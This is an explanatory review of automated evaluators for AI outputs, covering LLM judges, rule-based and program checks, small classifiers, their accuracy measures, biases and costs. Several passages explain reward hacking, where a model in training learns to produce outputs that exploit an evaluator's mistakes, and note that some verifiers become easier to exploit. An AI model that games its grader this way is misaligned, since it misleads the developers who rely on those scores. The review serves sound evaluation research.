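# Replacing large-model judges with small models, rules and hybrids: accuracy, auditability and monitoring

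## What an automated evaluator does and how its accuracy is measured

An automated evaluator is a program or model that grades an AI system's output without a person judging each item. Developers use evaluators to score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), to decide which answers earn a reward during training, and to look for harmful content in deployed systems. Since 2023 the usual evaluator for open-ended answers has been an LLM judge, a large language model that gets grading instructions in its prompt and returns a verdict. An LLM judge is flexible, but it requires a call to a large model for every item, and the reasons for its verdicts are hard to check. Fixed rules, short programs and small trained models cost far less to run. Whether one of them can replace the large model depends on the task and on which mistakes the user can tolerate.

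### The task and its settings

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes evaluation as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference, and returns a result, an explanation and feedback for improving the item. Most of the cheaper evaluators return only the result, such as "accept" or "reject" from a string match or a probability from a classifier. The criteria may be contained in the code or the training data, or written out as a rubric, which lists explicit conditions for each score. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, compares a benchmark to an exam, in which the dataset is the question paper, the metric is the grading scale and the evaluator is the teacher. Changing the evaluator can change the scores even when the dataset and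 metric stay the same.

An evaluator's job is much simpler when it has a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer, because it only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. A literal comparison can still get this wrong. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "2.00" and "2$", which should count as equal but which a literal comparison treats as different. Many tasks have no reference answer. One question in MT-bench, a set of 80 conversational test questions, asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the set, describes writing a rule-based program for such questions as extremely challenging.

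Evaluators also differ in whether they score one answer (pointwise grading) or pick the better of two (pairwise grading). One method can't safely replace the other. Li and colleagues point out that an LLM judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet fail to choose A when it sees both together. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. In a deliberately hard test with pairs of very similar answers, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases when they swapped the order. Pairwise grading also needs a second answer, and RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* notes that in some open-ended domains there is none. Most of the cheaper evaluators work pointwise. The programs in *Codifying the Judge* (2026), for instance, score each response separately, and two responses are compared by their scores.

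How the verdict is used matters at least as much. On a one-off benchmark, an evaluator's mistakes distort a published score. In training, the verdict is the reward, so the model shifts towards whatever the evaluator scores highly. A mistake that was rare in the test data can then become common, because the model learns to produce outputs that trigger it. This is called reward hacking. In live monitoring, the evaluator has to process a large stream of text quickly and cheaply, and the harmful items it has to detect may be very rare.

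### The kinds of evaluator

An LLM judge receives its instructions in a prompt and has no training for the particular grading task. A rule-based check is a fixed program that accepts or rejects an output. Examples include a string match, a test of whether two formulas are equivalent, and a unit test that runs code and compares the result with the expected one.

A program judge is also code, but it scores open-ended answers. A language model usually writes it once, and it then runs without further model calls. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, generate such programs to grade search results. In one example, a search for the year the Salvation Army began, the program checks whether each passage is about the right subject, whether it contains the founding date, and how much of the text is about something else. A fixed formula turns the results into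 a grade from 0 to 3. Program judges are not always entirely separate from trained models, since the programs for factuality and safety in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) call small trained classifiers.

Small trained models are either encoder classifiers or fine-tuned judges. An encoder classifier reads a text and returns a label or a probability instead of writing anything. The one that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained has 210 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on an Apple M1 processor. A fine-tuned judge is a language model trained further on examples of grading. A small language model can also be prompted to grade without such training. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models used this way, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Papers on mathematics and code often use the term "verifier"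 for something that decides whether an answer is correct, which any of these evaluators can do.

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's internal numerical state as it processes a text. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that small models that write poorly still have usable information about a text's quality in their internal states, and that a probe can extract it.

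A cascade combines evaluators so that a cheap one decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests a cascade that treats a case as clear when the classifier's own confidence is high. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule first, and a model checks only the answers that the rule rejects. A cascade saves more when it passes on a smaller share of cases.

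### History

Before language models could grade, researchers relied on measures of word overlap such as BLEU, designed for translations, and ROUGE, designed for summaries. Both count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference, which makes them poor measures of fluency and coherence. In *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023), the rank correlation between the single-word version of ROUGE and human ratings of summaries was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the quality rated (1 would be a perfect match). A few months later, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other, and LLM judging spread quickly. Its cost then drew attention. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* proposed in 2025 that a language model should write the grading program instead of doing the grading. Work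 on cheaper evaluators continued in 2026, including an encoder from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues in April and search-grading programs from Agichtein and colleagues in November. Those programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic to write and nothing in model calls afterwards. Official guidance has been more cautious. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a joint document from ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to weigh LLM graders against rule-based ones, considering how complex the outputs are.

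### Measures of accuracy

An evaluator that accepts or rejects answers can err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one. The standard measures count these errors in different ways. Huang and colleagues ran three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to mathematics problems and found precision above 99% and an average recall of 86%. Suppose a checker with recall 0.86 and precision 0.99 grades 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct.

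| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 688 | 112 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 7 | 193 | 200 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts (688 of 800, or 0.86). Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct (688 of 695, or 0.99). Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects (193 of 200, or 0.965). Agreement, or accuracy, is the share of all verdicts that are right (881 of 1,000). In monitoring, the "positive" items are usually the harmful ones, so recall is the share of harmful items that the evaluator flags.

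The benchmark score that comes out is 69.5%, and the truth is 80%. An acceptance from this checker is almost always right, and the score is still more than ten points too low, because the 112 rejected correct answers far outnumber the 7 accepted wrong ones. In general, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it out for LLM judges,

reported score = true accuracy × recall + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

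Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones. The point where overstatement turns to understatement depends on the judge's two error rates, and for the checker above it is a true accuracy of 20%. If a weak model gets only 100 of 1,000 answers right, the checker accepts 86 of those and about 32 of the 900 wrong ones, so the reported accuracy is 11.8% when the true figure is 10%. The checker's precision falls from 99% to 73%, although its recall and specificity are unchanged. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of correct answers in the sample. Recall and specificity do not depend on that share, and anyone who knows both can estimate the true accuracy from the reported score.

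Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance. The checker accepts 69.5% of answers and 80% are correct, so two independent graders accepting answers at those rates would agree on 0.695 × 0.80 + 0.305 × 0.20, or 61.7%, of the items by chance. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The observed agreement is 88.1%, so kappa is (0.881 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.617), or about 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to graded scales and to more than two raters. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so with no ties, a tau of 0.90 means that 95% of pairs are in the same order.

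All of these need a set of true labels, which in practice often come from a large model. Huang and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o and compared 1,000 of them with human judgements, finding a kappa of 0.93. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used labels from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which agreed with human graders on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations. Both levels of agreement are high, but when two evaluators differ by only a point or two on such labels, the difference may come from errors in the labels.

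### Why equal accuracy can give different rankings

Most people who run a benchmark want to know which model is better, and an evaluator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will identify the better model. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from practice with 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a safety rule. An evaluator that passed every response would be right 91.7% of the time and find no violations. The paper compares two real candidates. Judge A has recall 0.76 and specificity 0.85, while Judge B has recall 0.57 and specificity 0.92. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, and also the higher kappa if it is calculated from the same counts, about 0.42 to 0.38.

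Collot and colleagues argue that A is the better choice for comparing models. If an evaluator has the same error rates for every model, the gap it measures between two models is the true gap multiplied by recall + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so a true ten-point difference in violations appears as 6.1 points under A and 4.9 under B, and the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from sampling noise. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, ranks evaluators in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

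Shrinkage of this kind preserves the order of the models, apart from noise, as long as J is positive. The order can reverse when error rates differ between models. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 760. One evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of each model's correct answers and makes no other mistakes, so the scores are 720 and 684. A second evaluator also makes 156 mistakes, all wrong rejections, but 136 are on model A's answers, perhaps because A phrases them unusually, and 20 are on model B's, so the scores are 664 and 740. Both evaluators are right on 92.2% of the 2,000 answers, but the first scores A higher and the second scores B higher.

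Both rule-based evaluators and LLM judges can be less accurate on some models than on others, which can change how the models rank. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues graded 36 models with regular expressions, which are text patterns that pick out the final answer, and compared the results with their reference labels. On multiple-choice tasks, the patterns lowered Qwen-3 32B's measured accuracy by about 24 points and its rank by 18 places, while Gemma-3 4B lost no accuracy and rose 6 places. Nearly all of Qwen's loss came from answers that the patterns extracted but that did not exactly match the key, rather than from answers they failed to find. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one LLM judge scored it 12.7 points lower and another 11.5 points lower. The first judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on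 Gemma's, which is close to guessing, and a single accuracy figure pooled over models would have hidden this difference.

### Where the positions part

Defenders of each kind of evaluator can usually cite a good agreement figure. They disagree mostly about how far such a figure applies outside the test that produced it, which depends on the answers to four questions.

An evaluator's measured accuracy may not carry over to new tasks or new models. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the small model that was best at marking answers right or wrong ranked ninth at scoring the open-ended conversations in MT-bench.

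Accuracy on a fixed test set can be a misleading guide to how reliable an evaluator will be when a model trains against it. Huang and colleagues found that some verifiers became more accurate on such a test set after fine-tuning but also easier to exploit in training.

An auditor can follow a program line by line, whereas a classifier gives a probability without reasons. An LLM judge can write an explanation, but Agichtein and colleagues observe that it remains difficult to verify which criteria determined the verdict.

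The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. A sample drawn before launch stops being representative when the graded models or their users change, so to keep the evaluator accurate, its operator has to notice the change and pay for new labels.

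## The case for keeping a large model as the judge

The main argument for an LLM judge is that it needs little preparation. A classifier first has to be trained on labelled examples of the task, and someone writing a rule has to work out in advance what an acceptable answer looks like. An LLM judge needs only a written rubric. If the rubric changes, the user edits the prompt and runs the grading again.

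The case for a large judge is strongest where every question has its own criteria. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 413 questions on US law, and practising attorneys wrote a separate list of pass-or-fail criteria for each one, 9.4 on average. Many of the roughly 3,900 criteria concern a particular statute or ruling and so apply to only one question. Nobody is going to collect training labels for each criterion, and a program would have to recognise a correct legal conclusion however it was worded. Defenders of LLM judges add that the model writes out reasons with its verdict, which a person can check when a grade looks wrong, although the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict.

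### How a single-rubric grader works

The simplest LLM judge makes one call per answer. RAND calls this the single-rubric method, and it works as follows.

1. The developer writes the fixed part of the prompt: an instruction that describes the grading task, and a scale that describes each possible score. For HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and model responses, the scale runs from 0 (the response refuses) to 3 (it fully complies). Further rules settle borderline cases. A harmful response still counts if it carries a warning, for example, and a request for code counts as fulfilled only if the response contains code.
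2. For each item, a program inserts the question and the response into the prompt.
3. The model returns a short justification and a score. RAND set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the output, to zero.
4. The program reads the score from the reply and stores it.

Small choices in the judging procedure affect the result. The standard prompt for RewardBench 2, a test set for judges, asks for an explanation before the score, so that the score can depend on the explanation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that moving the explanation improves some measures and worsens others, and that batching judgements to reduce the number of model calls generally makes the judgements worse.

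### RAND's comparison of five methods

In April 2026 RAND published a test of whether more elaborate methods improve on the single rubric. In metaprompting, a language model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and worked examples. The list-of-items method uses a separate model call to score each element the answer should contain as one or zero, then adds up the scores. Criteria decomposition breaks the rubric into a weighted tree of criteria and subcriteria. Prompt optimization uses the DSPy software framework to search for the wording that gives the lowest error. Because expert grades were scarce, RAND tuned the decomposition weights and the DSPy prompts on synthetic examples that one model wrote and another checked.

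The four benchmarks all came with expert grades. PERSUADE supplied 235 school essays and HarmBench 596 responses. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. TwistDNA has six tasks in which an AI agent tries to order DNA from a supplier, and seven models made ten runs each. RAND measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score as a percentage of the scale, so an error of 10% on HarmBench's 0-to-3 scale is 0.3 of a point. The single-rubric errors were:

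| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 11.4 | 15.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 14.6 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 13.3 | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Baseline model | 28.6 (Prometheus 2) | 34.6 (Prometheus 1) | – | 12.9 (GPT-4.1 nano) |
| Non-expert people | 15.9 | – | 18.7 | – |

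In RAND's main result, the single rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 points. The larger gains come from HarmBench, where the five judges beat Prometheus 1, an open model fine-tuned for grading, by 21 to 25 points. The 9-point gain comes from TwistDNA, where the baseline was GPT-4.1 nano, itself a prompted model, because the transcripts were too long for Prometheus to process. RAND attributes the Prometheus models' poor results mainly to the old, weak models they were built on. The study is therefore good evidence against using Prometheus, but it provides much less evidence about a current small model trained on the task at hand, which RAND did not test.

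The loss from using a smaller judge varied widely by model and benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly better than GPT-4.1 on essays but 3.2 points worse on biology. GPT-4o mini trailed GPT-4o by 1 point on essays and by 4 to 6 points on the other benchmarks. On BioTAQ, the list-of-items method lowered the error of all three smaller judges, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, but raised the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. RAND suggests that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt.

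The other added techniques mostly made the judges less accurate. Decomposition raised every judge's error on both benchmarks where RAND applied it. Metaprompting made little difference on essays for most judges, but on HarmBench it raised error rates to between 44% and 52%, worse than Prometheus. The DSPy prompt raised GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench from 9.8% to 46.9% and left GPT-4.1 mini's almost unchanged. RAND suspects that the optimizer fitted the synthetic examples too closely.

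RAND's comparison of models with people is only a pilot. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants without an advanced background in biology graded the BioTAQ answers. In RAND's most conservative analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, but the biology difference was not statistically significant. RAND calculated that the essay sample was too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably. GPT-4.1 was clearly cheaper, at $0.19 for 47 essays compared with $300 for a person. The five models RAND tested as judges were already old when the study appeared. Four came from OpenAI, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

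### Averaging repeated verdicts

RAND ran each judge once, reasoning that scores vary little at temperature zero. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) found more variation. It used 1,753 queries from RewardBench 2, each with four answers. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and is correct only if the right answer gets the highest score, with no ties. Averaging eight scores instead of using one raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% at temperature zero, and from 71.7% to 81.5% at temperature 1, where scores vary more.

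Lail and Markham also added one sentence of criteria for each type of task. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. These criteria alone brought GPT-5.4 to 74.7% accuracy at almost no cost. Accuracy rose most in mathematics, by 12 points, and next most in safety, by 3.3.

The best result, 85.8%, came from Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight scores and the added sentence, at 1.3 times the cost of asking GPT-5.4 once. The reported gain of 13.5 points compares this with a single verdict from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger and more expensive model. Within the GPT-5.4 family, averaging eight scores added 9.8 points for the full model, 14.4 for mini and 19.1 for nano. This brought nano to 71.4%, about the same as a single verdict from the full model, at 0.4 times the cost. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of the gain from averaging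 eight.

Some of this improvement comes from breaking ties, which count as mistakes. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of comparisons with single scores and 4.5% with eight. Choosing randomly between the tied answers would have recovered part of the difference without any extra scores. Lail and Markham also switched reasoning off, and averaging may help less when a judge reasons before scoring, because its scores may be less noisy. The weakest category was precise instruction following, which tests explicit constraints such as formatting. The best configuration scored 68.1% and GPT-5.4 with both techniques scored 48.8%, although many such constraints are easy to check with a few lines of code.

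Combining different models is less dependable than repeating one. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites an earlier finding that three models together agreed better with examiners than the best of them alone, but other results go the opposite way. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models vote on 1,000 olympiad proofs. The majority matched the human pass-or-fail decision 86.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the best model alone. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median of three LLM judges was less accurate than the best single judge on every dataset, by up to 14.7 points. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used judges' scores as training rewards and found that a plain average did no better than the best judge. The panel did better than the best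 judge once they gave confident judges more weight and discarded answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. Averaging repeated scores from one model cancels their random errors, but adding a weak model brings in systematic errors that remain in the average.

### Newer judges on expert work

Frontier models do well on expert material when the criteria are concrete. Before using an LLM judge on their legal benchmark, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three models mark the same 341 criteria. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of the criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched it on 86.5%. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4%.

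This result does not show that the models were better than the attorneys, because a majority vote removes some of the noise in individual opinions and is therefore easier to match than another individual. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) makes the same point about a similar result. An agreement rate of 83.4% between pairs of attorneys implies that the average attorney sided with the majority on about 91.7% of the criteria. That figure is too generous as a benchmark, because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority. The fair human benchmark lies between 83.4% and 91.7%, and the models are close to it.

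Large-model judges agree with people even more often on some technical tasks. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting matched people on 96% of 941 decisions about an agent's work. In *CheckerBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 matched people on 92.7% of 600 judgements about tools that search code for flaws.

An LLM judge's agreement with humans falls sharply when it has to rate quality on a scale. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with three human annotators on human-rights cases. All three models agreed with the annotators on 96% to 98% of the labels for whether something occurred, but their quality scores correlated with the human average at only 0.16 to 0.33. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern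 across 49 studies. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Physicians agreed with one another hardly any better on complex reasoning, and their disagreement would also limit a small model trained on their labels, so these low figures are a weak argument for replacing the LLM judge.

The choice of judge matters too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested models on 50 medical items, each with verdicts from several physicians. Gemini scored 0.8 points below the physicians' level of agreement with each other, and another model, Luna, scored 24.6 points below it. The margin of error is wide because there were so few items.

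Grayzel provides the clearest prices. Grading one proof against a reference proof cost $0.162 with Claude Opus 4.7, $0.035 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.0016 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. On a sample of 200 proofs, the three matched the human pass-or-fail decision 85.5%, 84.0% and 87.5% of the time, respectively, a statistical tie. Failing every proof would have matched 71.5% of the time. The two expensive models were better at ranking proofs by quality, with rank correlations of about 0.71 against 0.62 for GPT-OSS-120B. Grayzel also cites a study without reference proofs in which cheap judges trailed by about 10%. For pass-or-fail grading against a reference, switching to a cheaper prompted model already provides much of the saving that people hope to get from small trained models.

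### Known faults and their remedies

LLM judges have several well-documented biases, and the size of each depends heavily on the model and the test. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured these biases in five judges from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of answers that deserve a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always prefers the same side.

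When the two answers were identical, their order hardly mattered (0.04 at most), but it has a much larger effect when the answers differ slightly. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen models compare answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of close ones, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 43.6% of close pairs. Some of this inconsistency is random variation, which their measure does not separate from order bias. The usual remedy, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls and produces many ties on close pairs. Scoring each answer separately avoids order bias.

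Length bias varies between models in both size and direction. When Soumik padded an answer to nearly three times its length, Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) preferred the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short one (−0.12). Developers can tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or correct for length statistically afterwards. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the bias as persistent despite such corrections.

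Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, so readability alone does not explain the judges' preference. Where layout is not part of the task, the direct remedy is to strip the formatting before grading. Soumik also tested a general remedy that combines a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair in both orders. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%, at about a fifteenth of Sonnet's price.

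A judge can also be inconsistent across pairs, preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the judge changing its criteria depending on which answers it is comparing. They had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, which reduced these contradictions by 11.0% and cases where swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict by 16.1%. Having copies of a model debate the verdict usually made consistency worse. When different graduate students judged the two orders of a close pair, their verdicts conflicted 33.2% of the time, a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

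Judges may favour answers from their own model family. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol overestimated the success rates of all four models it graded, its own by slightly more (2.0 points) than the others' (0.9 to 1.5 points). The standard remedy, listed in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), is to use a judge from a different family. However, Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 27 of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed used only GPT models as judges, and 36 reported no bias testing. They warn that a judge trained on the same data as the model it grades can miss the same errors, and so may give wrong answers a high score.

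## The case for writing the criterion as code

A program always returns the same verdict on the same input, and it costs almost nothing to run. When the criterion changes, the developer edits a few lines and regrades the whole dataset without paying for new model calls. Foreseeing every acceptable answer is least difficult when the program has a known answer or end state to compare with.

### How a rule checks a known answer

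A rule-based check for mathematics usually works in three steps.

1. Extraction. The prompt tells the model to finish in a fixed format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked for "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and a regular expression then picked out the text after the colon. If the model does not follow the format, the program finds nothing to compare and marks the answer wrong.
2. Normalization. The program removes differences that do not matter, such as extra spaces, dollar signs and the formatting commands of LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write formulas.
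3. Equivalence test. The simplest programs compare the two strings character by character. Better ones parse both answers into mathematical expressions and use algebra software, such as the Python library SymPy, to test whether they are equal, for instance by checking that their difference simplifies to zero.

Suppose the reference answer is 0.5π and the model finishes with "Final answer: π/2". The program extracts π/2, parses both expressions, finds that their difference is zero and accepts the answer, which a plain string comparison would have rejected.

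Suppose the reference answer to a geometry problem is π/2 and the model finishes with 90°. The angles are the same, but a program that drops the degree sign compares 90 with about 1.57 and rejects a correct answer. Huang and colleagues give this example, along with "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A programmer can add a conversion for each such case once somebody notices it. Other cases depend on the question, which this kind of rule doesn't take as input. For example, a bare "90" is correct if the question asked for degrees but not if it asked for radians.

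Notation causes similar failures. One problem in the same study is to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon meet. The reference answer uses the symbol for "n choose 4", and the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. The checker rejected the model's answer even though the two expressions are equal.

### Precision and recall on mathematics and science

To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected answers from several models. They ran three open-source checkers on the answers of one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They repeated the test on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. The table gives each checker's recall.

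| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was about 99% or higher on all the mathematics sets and at least 98% on the science set.

The study's headline average recall of 86% and its 78% recall on Skywork-OR1, the hardest mathematics set, are both for the VERL checker alone, which mainly compares strings. The two checkers that parse formulas average 92% and 93% on mathematics, so switching to one of them removes about half of the wrong rejections and requires almost no extra resources. On science questions, even the best of the three checkers rejected 42% of the correct answers, so better parsing does not solve the problem there. Recall also falls when stronger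 models write the answers.

High precision depends on the answers being fairly simple. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. In their early experiments, Math-Verify often failed on such answers. It treated two formulas as different when they differed only in the order of their terms, the typeface of the imaginary unit i, or the letter used as the index of a product, such as n or m.

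They then built Principia VerifyBench, a test set for verifiers. They sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, half accepted only by Math-Verify and half only by o3. Two people judged each answer, and the 168 on which they agreed became the test set.

| Verifier | Kind | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rule | 6.0% |
| CompassVerifier 3B | Fine-tuned | 81.6% |
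| general-verifier 1.5B | Fine-tuned | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier 7B | Fine-tuned | 88.7% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | Fine-tuned | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompted | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Prompted | 93.5% |
| o3 | Prompted | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompted | 94.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted | 95.2% |

Math-Verify's 6.0% comes from a set containing only items on which it and o3 disagreed. Exactly one of them is right on each item, so their scores must add up to 100%. The 6.0% therefore shows only that o3 was right in 94% of these disagreements, and it doesn't measure Math-Verify's general accuracy. The differences among the better models are also small, with Qwen3-4B beating CompassVerifier 32B by one item.

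More surprisingly, Math-Verify's published precision and recall imply that it accepted 93 of the 168 answers, of which only 5 were correct. A rule can therefore accept wrong answers on complicated formulas as well as reject right ones. Wrong acceptances were very rare on the simpler answers in Huang and colleagues' mathematics sets. It is unclear how common such mistakes are in ordinary use, because the sample took equal numbers of disagreements in each direction regardless of how often each kind occurs.

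Benchmark designers often avoid these difficulties by asking only questions with a number or a multiple-choice letter as the answer. But multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model can derive by itself, even when a rule grades them perfectly. Aggarwal and colleagues took mathematics and engineering questions from the multiple-choice benchmark SuperGPQA and removed the options. The accuracy of o3 fell from 69.1% to 57.2%, and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 53.7%. Some drop is expected because a model can no longer guess from the options. But in the example they examined closely, Qwen3-235B had used the options to work backwards to the answer, and it went wrong without them.

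### What regular expressions do to a ranking

Extraction and matching failures distort rankings because they affect some models more than others, as Qwen-3 32B's fall of about 18 places on multiple-choice tasks showed. The effect varied even within the Qwen-3 family. In the same comparison of 36 models, Qwen-3 14B lost 19 points of measured accuracy and fell 13 places, while the much smaller Qwen-3 4B lost 3 points and rose 3 or 4 places.

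The cause depended on the task. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, Llama-3 70B departed from the requested format more than 60% of the time. It lost 13 places and 30 points, 29 of them because of failed extraction. On reading-comprehension tasks, where the model must find the answer in a passage, the Gemma-3 models followed the format almost perfectly and still lost 12 to 31 points. The checker for these tasks used a version of ROUGE, which marked down long answers because they overlapped too little with the short reference answers. All 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models listed in the study lost at least 12 points on these tasks.

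A developer can easily detect extraction failures by counting the answers from which the program extracted nothing. Matching failures are harder to notice because they look like wrong answers in the results. Somebody has to reread a sample of the rejected answers to find them.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is a skill in its own right. A benchmark of instruction following should penalise models that lack this skill, but if a benchmark of mathematics or factual knowledge also penalises them, its scores reflect format-following as well as the subject being tested.

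The rules did best on the simplest answers. The rule-based checker Math-Verify matched the reference label 94.4% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. It matched only 73.3% of the time on MATH, where many answers are formulas.

### Rules for web agents and software

A rule can check the state of a website after an AI agent has worked on it in a browser, which is useful because there is often no single answer to compare. WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks that run their own copies of shops, forums and other sites, use four kinds of check: string matches on the agent's reply, programs that inspect the contents of a page, queries about images on a page, and comparisons of the final web address.

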